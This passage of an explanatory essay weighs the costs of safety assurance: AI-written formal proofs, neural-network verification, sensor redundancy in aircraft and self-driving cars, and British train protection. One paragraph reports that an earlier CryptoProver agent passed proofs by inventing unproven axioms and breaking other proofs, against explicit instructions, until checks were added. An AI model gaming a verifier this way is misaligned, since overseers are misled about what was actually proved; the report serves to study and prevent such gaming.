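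Models can now do this for very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel had Claude formalise a recent result in financial mathematics, a field he says he knows little about. The work took three weeks on an ordinary subscription and produced over 100,000 lines.

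For software, the best comparison of labour comes from SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Ho, Fournet and colleagues report that they first spent about six months verifying one mathematical component of one algorithm. By September 2026, an AI agent could formalise, program and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. The code was well suited to proof because it is written in Rust, which excludes many memory errors that the seL4 team had to rule out by proof, and because cryptographic algorithms have published standards that can serve as specifications. The tools also improved during the project, so Ho and colleagues decline to say how much of the gain is due to AI.

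They also used agents to repair proofs when the code or tools changed. Cheap repairs would reduce the cost of proving each new version, which made proof unsuitable for products that change every few months.

The developers of Curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, had three people work on a proof for five months. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. The verifier reported 2,031 successful checks, at about 23 cents each. This comparison overstates the savings, because people had already written the main specifications and a library of trusted mathematical facts, and the fee excludes the labour of building CryptoProver.

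An earlier version of the system cost $1,452 and reported success on 97.1% of the library, but a manual audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the AI had made up. The checker accepts axioms, which are statements, without proof, so an agent that can add them can assume whatever it is supposed to show. All but one of the 11 were false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked locally but broke proofs elsewhere. The agent had ignored instructions forbidding both practices. It never changed the specification it was supposed to prove, because an automatic check prevented this. Sun and colleagues therefore added checks that reject any new axiom and any proof that breaks another part of the library. The same model, starting afresh, then proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

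### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the method to ordinary software not designed for proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The work started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds these libraries huge numbers of random inputs to make them crash. Each test already contains a simple specification, which is that the program should end normally whatever the input. Anthropic turned this specification into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 megabytes.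 The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's pace of 200,000 lines in 11 person-years, people would have needed about 10,000 person-years to write that much. The work took a few weeks, and the announcement has 15 authors. If all of them had worked on it full time for a month, the total would be a little over one person-year, excluding the cost of computing and existing tools. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because people write shorter proofs than models do.

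The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Claude patched bugs as it worked, so some proofs apply to repaired versions of the code. It failed to prove some targets.

The guarantee holds only for programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and servers have other processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. The proof also doesn't show that a program's results are correct, so an image library could satisfy it and still display pictures upside down.

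A month later, Google DeepMind proved much richer properties of a single product. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) connected the security guarantees of Signal's protocol to its unmodified machine code. One of these guarantees, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof during the four-week project. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover two-person conversations but not key generation. When the team put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved that each one violated a security theorem.

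### What people still have to supply

A program can satisfy its specification without doing what the programmer wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a proof checker will not detect that this requirement is missing.

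The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of security definitions and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. A mistake in those lines could make the 6.5 million lines of proof irrelevant. The company Succinct used Claude to check a paper on cryptographic protocols and reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the corresponding trusted part was harder to write than the proofs. The proofs still exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics by showing that a protocol's privacy property was slightly weaker than its designers had claimed.

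The environment in which verified code runs can also cause problems. In 2025 a cryptographic library that the firm Cryspen advertised as formally verified turned out to have a defect that could give different results on different machines. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises Cryspen for fixing the defect without a public warning. Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the firm had always told users what it verified and under which assumptions, though it also began rewriting its documentation to make this clearer. The case shows that a buyer who sees the word "verified" still needs to check what was proved and under which assumptions.

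Verifying machine code directly, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, removes the need to trust the compiler, but it requires an exact model of the processor. The security firm Zellic is building one for the x86 processors found in most PCs, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a first proof that covers an entire program. Once such a model is built, many later proofs can reuse it.

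In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argues that proofs will become far cheaper, and that people will want them because nobody can read all the code that AI produces. He expects writing the specification to become the hard part, but thinks it is much quicker than writing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reply that specification and modelling have already become the bottleneck. They work for a firm that sells expertise in both, though they also welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs and say that AI lets them attempt larger targets.

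The hours recorded on LOCK, the secure operating system of the late 1980s, give a rough idea of how much work people could still have to do. If AI had done all the proofs, lemmas and matching of specification to code, people would still have had to write the specifications. That took about 8,400 of the 37,581 hours, assuming the time spent on specifications and lemmas was proportional to their length. The cost of formal assurance would have fallen by nearly four fifths, but this would not have brought LOCK many more customers.

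The 2026 projects are some evidence that cost had been an obstacle, since the use of proof grew quickly once the price fell. However, most are demonstrations by AI companies, not purchases by firms that had earlier declined to use proof because of its price. The projects also concentrate on code with a ready-made specification, such as a published standard or the rule that a program must not crash. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, from another firm that sells verification, still considers formal verification uneconomical in most settings and recommends it for software on which many other systems depend, where the remaining expert work is spread over the most users.

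### Large neural networks

A neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic, but its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that no programmer chose. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any given pattern of positive and zero outputs, the whole network is a linear formula that a computer can check easily. But *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, so 10 neurons allow up to 1,024 and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

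*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Verification programs therefore first calculate limits on what each neuron can output. If a neuron is positive for every permitted input, it doesn't double the number of cases. But the limits are often too loose. If two neurons both output the same unknown value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that considers each neuron separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. The program then splits the problem into smaller cases, and in a large network there are soon too many to check.

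Researchers compare such programs in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 benchmarks included the ACAS Xu networks, which are experimental collision-avoidance software for aircraft. Each had 300 neurons and about 13,000 learned numbers. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, had about 138 million learned numbers, but a test on such a network may allow only a few values in the image to change. The transformers in the benchmarks, which have the same basic architecture as language models, had fewer than 100,000 learned numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion.

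For most uses of neural networks, engineers cannot even write the specification. ACAS Xu has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can state exactly when it should advise a turn. For an image classifier, the usual property is that tiny changes to one picture do not change the answer. That leaves out nearly every picture the network will process, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, let alone of a harmless answer from a chatbot. AI-written proofs do little to solve this problem. Some researchers settle for statistical certificates instead of exact proofs.

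*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding the problem by verifying a network's proposed actions rather than the network itself. This requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a proposed action meets the specification in that model. For example, an AI could suggest how to run an electricity grid, and a much simpler program would carry out the plan only if it came with a valid proof that no line would overload.

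The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI. Its early grants went largely to mathematical theory and tools for writing world models and specifications, and it plans demonstrations in bounded fields such as energy and telecommunications. Success there would not give a guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the human body or a whole society accurately enough for a proof about the model to establish what will happen in reality. The objection is much weaker for an electricity grid, where engineers already simulate the physics every day, than for an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people.

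## Redundant sensors and computers in aircraft and cars

Carmakers cannot prove that a camera's software will recognise a pedestrian, because nobody can write a formal specification of one. But they can add a different kind of sensor that may detect what the camera misses. Aircraft makers have installed two or three copies of vital equipment for decades. Manufacturers pay most of the cost of this redundancy again for each aircraft or car they build.

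### What a second and a third component add

When two sensors disagree, the computer can't determine which is wrong, so it usually switches off the function and alerts a person. With three sensors, the computer can use the two that agree and keep working.

If each of *n* components fails with probability *p*, and they fail independently, then

probability that all fail = *p*ⁿ.

A majority vote among three goes wrong as soon as two of them fail, which has a probability of about 3*p*².

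A simple way to include common-cause failures is to let β stand for their share of a component's failures:

probability that all fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Extra components reduce only the second term. Suppose a component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and 5% of its failures have a common cause.

| Components | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 5% common cause |
|---:|---:|---:|
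| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 50.9 in a million |
| 3 | 0.001 in a million | 50.0 in a million |

If a whole-system failure causes $10 million of harm, the second component prevents about $9,500 of expected harm a year and the third about $9, although the two cost the same. An engineer would do better to spend the money for the third component on reducing β, the fraction of failures that disable all the components together, for example by buying the components from different makers or giving them separate power supplies.

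### Three of everything in an airliner

Under American and European rules, no single fault may destroy an airliner, and any combination of faults that could do so must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers have to calculate this probability because nobody can test a computer for a billion hours. If a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, three computers will all fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if 1% of the failures have a common cause, all three will fail together about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times too often. To meet the target, no more than one failure in 100,000 may have a common cause. Manufacturers therefore put the computers in different places, give them separate power supplies and sometimes use different processors.

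An aircraft cannot stop in flight when two computers disagree, so it often needs a third to identify the faulty one. In the 1960s, British engineers designed an automatic system for the Trident airliner to land in fog so thick that the pilots might see the runway too late to take over. An autopilot that switched itself off a few metres above the ground would have been more dangerous than no autopilot, so the Trident had three autopilot channels. If one was faulty, the other two could outvote it and finish the landing.

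Voting makes matters worse when the faulty sensors are in the majority. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. Water froze inside two of the three sensors, and both stuck at similar values. The computers rejected the third sensor, the only one working. The crew deliberately slowed down at low altitude to test the automatic stall protection, which did not operate.

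A third computer adds little to the price of an aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars and carries more than a hundred people. Every manufacturer must also meet the same safety target, so none can undercut the others by leaving the equipment out.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, an automatic trim function that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the two sensors.

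On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 report that a repair shop in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS in the same way on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

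A single faulty sensor could not set off the first version of MCAS. Boeing designed it for rare high-speed turns, and it activated only if both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where high acceleration is not expected, and dropped the acceleration condition. It also increased the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

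Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the automatic flight-control software, in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rules allowed a design that depended on one sensor for a hazard with that rating. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Those alarms distracted the crews in both 737 MAX crashes.

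The second sensor was already on every aircraft, so using it would have added no hardware cost, but it would have required more software and analysis, and perhaps more pilot training. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing strongly wanted to avoid such training and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft. The committee also published a 2015 message in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But investigators attributed the design mainly to the hazard rating, so cost was at most part of the reason.

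Boeing later estimated that the crashes and the grounding directly cost it about $20 billion. Avoiding a loss of that size would have justified almost any spending on a second signal, so Boeing had an incentive to add one but underestimated the probability of an accident. In the revised software, which US regulators approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

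### Programs written several times

Extra computers don't protect against a software bug if they all run the same program. On the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996, a number in the backup guidance computer became too large for the space reserved for it, and the computer shut down. The main computer, running identical software, did the same within a tenth of a second, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

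One possible remedy is to have several teams write the program separately from the same specification, then take a majority vote of the results. If the teams make independent mistakes, the formula *p*ⁿ applies to software too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

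Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

Based on the experiment's failure counts, a majority vote among three of the programs would have failed, on average, about 19 times less often than a single program. If the errors had been independent, it would have failed about 650 times less often. Supporters of the method objected that the programmers were students, not professionals, and that stricter rules would have kept the versions more independent. But the experiment showed that engineers can't simply assume that errors are independent. To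 claim one failure in a billion hours, they need to know how often different versions fail together.

Boeing reportedly planned separate software versions for the flight-control computers of its 777, which entered service in 1995. The teams writing them asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing's answers began to make their programs alike. The company decided to write one version and put the effort into checking it. It kept three computers, each with three different processors, and used different compilers to translate the program for them. Airbus continued to use different programs in the computers that command and monitor its flight controls.

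Writing a program three times is no doubt expensive, and part of the cost recurs with every change. But cost does not seem to have been the main reason for Boeing's decision, because a lower price would not have restored the independence that the teams had lost.

### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

In a car, redundancy can come from sensors that rely on different physical effects. A camera records colour and fine detail, so it can distinguish a red light from a green one, but it needs light and contrast, and software has to work out distances from the image. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's distance. It also measures speed directly, because movement changes the frequency of the echo. Radar works in darkness and fog, though its picture is coarse.

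Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an echo that arrives after 0.4 millionths of a second comes from an object 60 metres away. Millions of such measurements give a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, day or night. Thick fog scatters both laser light and visible light, so it can weaken lidar and cameras together, while radar is mostly unaffected.

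Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave an example of what is hard to detect with cameras when he explained why the company's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, stopped running at 11 p.m. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that, according to Musk, the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Tesla extended the service by one hour in October 2026, but it still closed an hour earlier than at its launch in June 2025. A company that saves money on sensors may therefore have to keep its cars off the road in difficult conditions.

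### From $75,000 to $200

John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, said in 2017 that a single top-range lidar had cost over $75,000 in 2009. These lidars spun on the car's roof and were practical only for research cars. Musk said in 2019 that "anyone relying on LiDAR is doomed", largely because of its cost.

The Chinese manufacturer Hesai began developing a $500 lidar in 2022. It got below that price by making its own lasers, receivers and driver components, according to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*. Hesai's ATX model, which went into mass production in 2025, sells for $200, while KrASIA puts the typical price of a lidar at more than $10,000.

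Hesai's accounts suggest that the low price is real. The company delivered 1.62 million units in 2025 and had revenue of $444 million, or about $274 per unit. It also made a profit, so it was not simply selling at a loss to win customers. Wang (2026) reports these figures in *Nation's lidar makers scaling up production*, and also that carmakers in China fitted 3.24 million lidars as standard equipment that year, 112% more than in 2024. More than 20% of new passenger cars there had one.

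Lidar use rose quickly as the price fell, which is fairly good evidence that cost had been an obstacle. But carmakers in China were also competing to offer better driver assistance, which would have raised demand at any price. Some Chinese companies, including the electric-car maker Xpeng, turned away from lidar even as it became cheap, according to KrASIA.

A rough calculation shows how much lidar's price matters. Volvo once estimated that lidar would reduce severe crashes by 20% (Smy, *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*). Human drivers in five areas where Waymo operates have about 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, according to Waymo's published benchmark. At that rate, a car driven 150,000 miles over its life would have a 3.2% chance of such a crash, and lidar would lower it by 0.63 percentage points. A $200 sensor is worth its price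 to society if the average crash of this kind does more than about $32,000 of harm. At $10,000, the harm would have to exceed $1.6 million, and at $75,000, nearly $12 million. Volvo was selling the feature when it forecast the 20% reduction, and the crash rate is for city streets, but even a much smaller benefit would probably justify $200.

The carmaker, however, bears little of the harm when a human is driving. An extra $200 per car is also not trivial for a company that sells many cars. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of $787 million, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Putting one $200 lidar in each car would have cost $97 million, about an eighth of that profit. At $10,000 each, the lidars would have cost about six times the profit.

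### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and has built its self-driving software around cameras. Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cars should manage with cameras and neural networks. At most, this shows that cameras can be enough to match human driving. Driving much better than humans might require other sensors, and present software may not get as much from a picture as a brain can.

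A sensor also costs more than its purchase price. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision team until 2022, has argued that each extra type of sensor needs suppliers, calibration and its own software, and that engineers must keep adapting to changes in the part. Besides the per-unit cost, a new sensor therefore brings one-off and per-version costs, which remain even if each lidar is cheap.

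Musk's third argument is that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the computer cannot determine which is correct when they disagree. This argument has some mathematical basis. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses an obstacle with a small probability *m* and reports one that isn't there with a small probability *f*.

| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
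| One sensor | *m* | *f* |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | *m*² | about 2*f* |
| Brake only if both do | about 2*m* | *f*² |

With either of these simple rules, the second sensor reduces one kind of error and roughly doubles the other. False alarms are dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Self-driving software doesn't have to use such a simple rule, however. Suppose a camera estimates the distance of a car ahead with a typical error of 3 metres and a lidar with an error of 1 metre. If the computer gives the lidar nine times as much weight, the error of the combined estimate is about 0.95 metres, slightly better than the lidar alone. If it gives them equal weight, the error is about 1.6 metres, which is worse than the lidar alone. Conflicting readings may therefore do harm, as Musk argues, if the software can't estimate how reliable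 each sensor is at a particular moment, but they are useful information if it can.

Tesla's experience gives the argument little support. In February 2022 the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints that Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years were braking for no apparent reason. Tesla had by then stopped fitting radar to the models concerned, so radar conflicts cannot have been the only source of false alarms. Complaint counts are too unreliable to show whether removing radar made unexpected braking more or less common.

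### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, radar and lidar together. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras may be enough to match human drivers or to assist them. But Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* quotes him as saying that with weaker sensors the improvement in safety "flattens out way too early". He estimates that each further nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work.

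The formula for common-cause failure shows why he might be right. A Tesla has several cameras, but darkness or glare can affect many of them at once, so adding another would reduce only the risk of cameras failing independently, which is already small. In one of Dolgov's examples, a lidar detected a pedestrian in a dust storm in Phoenix when almost nothing was visible on the cameras. Waymo processes the data from each kind of sensor separately before combining them, which should also keep a mistake in one from spreading to the others. But all three kinds of sensor depend on the same company's judgement of what matters on the road, and on the software that acts on the combined data.

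Waymo can also afford more equipment per car than a company that sells cars to the public. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in 2025 that the sensors cost about $400 on a Tesla Model Y and $9,300 on one of Waymo's Jaguars. Over 300,000 miles of taxi service, the $8,900 difference comes to about three cents a mile. Waymo operates its own cars, so it would also bear much more of the loss from a crash than the maker of a car with a human driver would.

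### What the crash data can show

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for driving | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| Estimated sensor cost per car (2025) | $400 | $9,300 |
| Robotaxis | Dozens (July 2026) | About 4,000 (October 2026) |
| Distance without a human driver | About 2 million miles (September 2026) | 271 million miles (June 2026) |

Waymo's fleet size comes from Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The figure for Tesla is much vaguer. According to The Standard, it comes from a financial analyst who asked in July why the company still had only dozens of robotaxis. Tesla's head of AI replied that even a few vehicles can cover many miles. Tesla has since added its two-seat Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September, and the company's total driverless distance includes those first weeks. In June Waymo was already driving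 4 million miles a week, so it covered that distance about every four days.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. Over the 271 million miles, its cars were in about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent, but rear-end collisions with injuries were only 48% less frequent, presumably because other drivers often run into the Waymo.

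Waymo chose the method and publishes the results itself, but it lists the federal report number of each crash so that others can check the count. It also adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, said in a June update by Waymo (2026) that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's.

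The data are less informative about deaths. German drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres per death, and at that rate human drivers would have had fewer than two fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Even sensors that detect every traffic cone can't prevent such incidents if the software doesn't understand which lane the cones close.

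Fortune (2026) has the most detailed early figures for Tesla. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune compared this with an average of one crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers and concluded that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often. That exaggerates the difference, because robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact, while people do not report about 60% of crashes that only damage property. If the 500,000-mile figure refers to crashes known to the police, people may actually crash closer to once every 200,000 miles, and the robotaxis would have crashed about 3.5 times as often. Tesla's own figure of a minor collision every 229,000 miles for people driving its cars gives a similar result. Most of these robotaxi trips had an employee on board who could intervene, so the software alone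 might have done worse.

In July 2026 Tesla reported over 380,000 miles without an employee on board and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This distance is too short to prove much. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance, with about a 29% chance of having none. The record since then is mixed at best. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but a comparable crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven and the severity of each crash.

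Waymo's safety record is clearly better documented than Tesla's, and its cars are probably safer, but the records don't show how much of the difference is due to lidar and radar. Waymo also has over a hundred times as much driverless experience, prepares detailed maps of each city in advance and uses different software, so its cars would very likely crash less often than Tesla's even if both had the same sensors. To isolate lidar's effect, someone would have to run the same software, trained equally well for each case, with and without lidar on the same roads. The crash data do show that cars with extra sensors can have a very low crash rate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that conflicts between sensors make driving dangerous.

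### Why Volvo dropped lidar

Volvo did the opposite of most Chinese carmakers. It had worked with the American lidar maker Luminar since 2018 and made a roof-mounted lidar standard on its electric EX90. In autumn 2025 it made the sensor optional, then removed it from the EX90 and the ES90, starting with the 2026 model year.

In a statement quoted in *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models* (Ismail, 2025), Volvo said it wanted to limit its "supply chain risk exposure" and accused Luminar of failing to meet its contract. Luminar disputed this and accused Volvo of breaking the agreement. Volvo's worry about Luminar was well founded, though losing Volvo, its largest customer, can only have made Luminar's position worse. Stumpf (2025), in *Volvo Bet Big On A Lidar Company. Why Is It Backing Off?*, reports that Luminar had $429 million of debt. So far that year, it had earned $18.8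 million from products and services that cost $26.8 million to provide. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025.

Owners lost no working feature when Volvo dropped lidar. According to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026), the software meant to use the lidar never arrived, and Volvo confirmed in July 2026 that it had given up developing it. The company paid owners in Norway about $1,900 each and offered those in the United States about $1,500 in optional packages. The EX90 still has five radars, eight exterior cameras and 16 ultrasonic sensors, so Volvo did not adopt Tesla's approach.

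There are some signs that Volvo abandoned lidar because of its cost. In the same month, Volvo announced that it would share more parts with its parent company Geely to save money. It also mentioned customer demand as a reason for making lidar optional, which suggests that some buyers did not want to pay for it. But Volvo has published no estimate comparing the sensor's cost with its benefit. The compensation reflects what Volvo thought it owed its customers, and is weak evidence of what it had paid Luminar.

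There is also no evidence on whether the sensor worked as a safety measure in these cars. Without the software, it could not prevent a crash or help show that the car was safe, so Volvo's forecast of 20% fewer severe crashes remained untested.

The price of lidar is the strongest argument against cost as Volvo's main reason. When Volvo dropped Luminar, Hesai was already selling a lidar for $200, and Volvo gave no sign of looking for another supplier. Hesai may have been an awkward choice because Volvo sells cars in the United States, where the Defense Department has listed Hesai as a Chinese military company. A replacement would also have needed a new design, new tests and the software that Volvo had failed to finish in several years. Cheap sensors would not have reduced these one-off costs much.

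The evidence therefore points more to a failed supplier and an unfinished product than to a sensor that was too expensive. Cost still mattered indirectly. Volvo had added the sensor to protect drivers if the others failed, but its only supplier, Luminar, was in financial trouble and selling below cost. A carmaker that relies on such a price may lose its supplier.

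## Automatic train protection: rejected on cost in Britain, required by law in the United States

Unlike Volvo, British Rail, the state-owned company that ran Britain's trains until the mid-1990s, published a detailed estimate of a safety system's costs and benefits. The system, automatic train protection (ATP), brakes a train that would otherwise pass a red signal or exceed a speed limit. British Rail counted harm to passengers as well as its own losses, so the estimate covered ATP's value to society and not only to the company. The benefits fell far short of the cost, and in 1995 the government decided not to fit ATP to the whole network. American officials got an even worse result for a similar system, but Congress made it compulsory.

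### How the system works

Railways learned to prevent signallers' mistakes long before they learned to prevent drivers' mistakes. Interlocking links the signals with the movable rails at junctions so that a signaller cannot set conflicting routes, but a driver can still miss a red signal. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, counted 167 fatal train collisions and derailments with known causes in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 1990 to 2010. Drivers passing red signals caused 61 of them and drivers going too fast caused 23, together about half.

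With ATP, equipment on the track sends the train information about the signals and speed limits ahead. A computer on board works out the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, using the relation

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration).

A train slowing by 1 metre per second every second needs about 560 metres to stop from 75 mph, but nearly 1.6 kilometres from 125 mph. The automatic train protection computer checks the speed continuously and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast.

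Automatic train protection (ATP) is more a safety feature than a form of assurance, but few expensive safety methods have such well-documented costs and benefits. Most of the cost is per unit, because the railway has to equip its signals and trains. Adding ATP to old signalling is especially expensive.

### The decision of March 1995

In December 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people. The cause was faulty signal wiring, which ATP would not have corrected. But Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, recommended that British Rail fit ATP to a large part of its network within five years. British Rail intended to equip the whole network, and set up pilot schemes on the Great Western and Chiltern lines out of London. By 1994 these had shown that the system worked.

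Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, gives British Rail's estimate that automatic train protection (ATP) would cost a net £759 million over 20 years. The accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for only about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides.

Evans converted the costs and benefits to 1994 values by discounting future amounts at 8% a year. On this basis ATP would have cost £482 million. It would have prevented casualties valued at £25 million, along with £32 million of damage and disruption.

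Valuing casualties requires an official value of preventing a fatality. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, so that on average it saves one of them. If each would pay £7.84 for it, the value of preventing one death is £784,000, the figure that Evans used for 1994. British Rail counted a major injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a two-hundredth. The £25 million therefore stands for about 32 deaths, and

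cost per life saved = (£482 million − £32 million) / 32 ≈ £14 million.

StrategicRISK gives the same figure of £14 million per life saved, based on an estimate of about 50 lives. Even if rail passengers' lives had been valued at £2 million each, as some people in the industry thought they should be, ATP would have cost seven times too much.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers, including railways, to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The main interpretation of this phrase comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, in which Lord Asquith held that an employer may omit a precaution if there is a "gross disproportion" between a small risk and the large sacrifice needed to avert it. This test is stricter than Learned Hand's because it adds a margin in favour of safety, but nobody has fixed its size.

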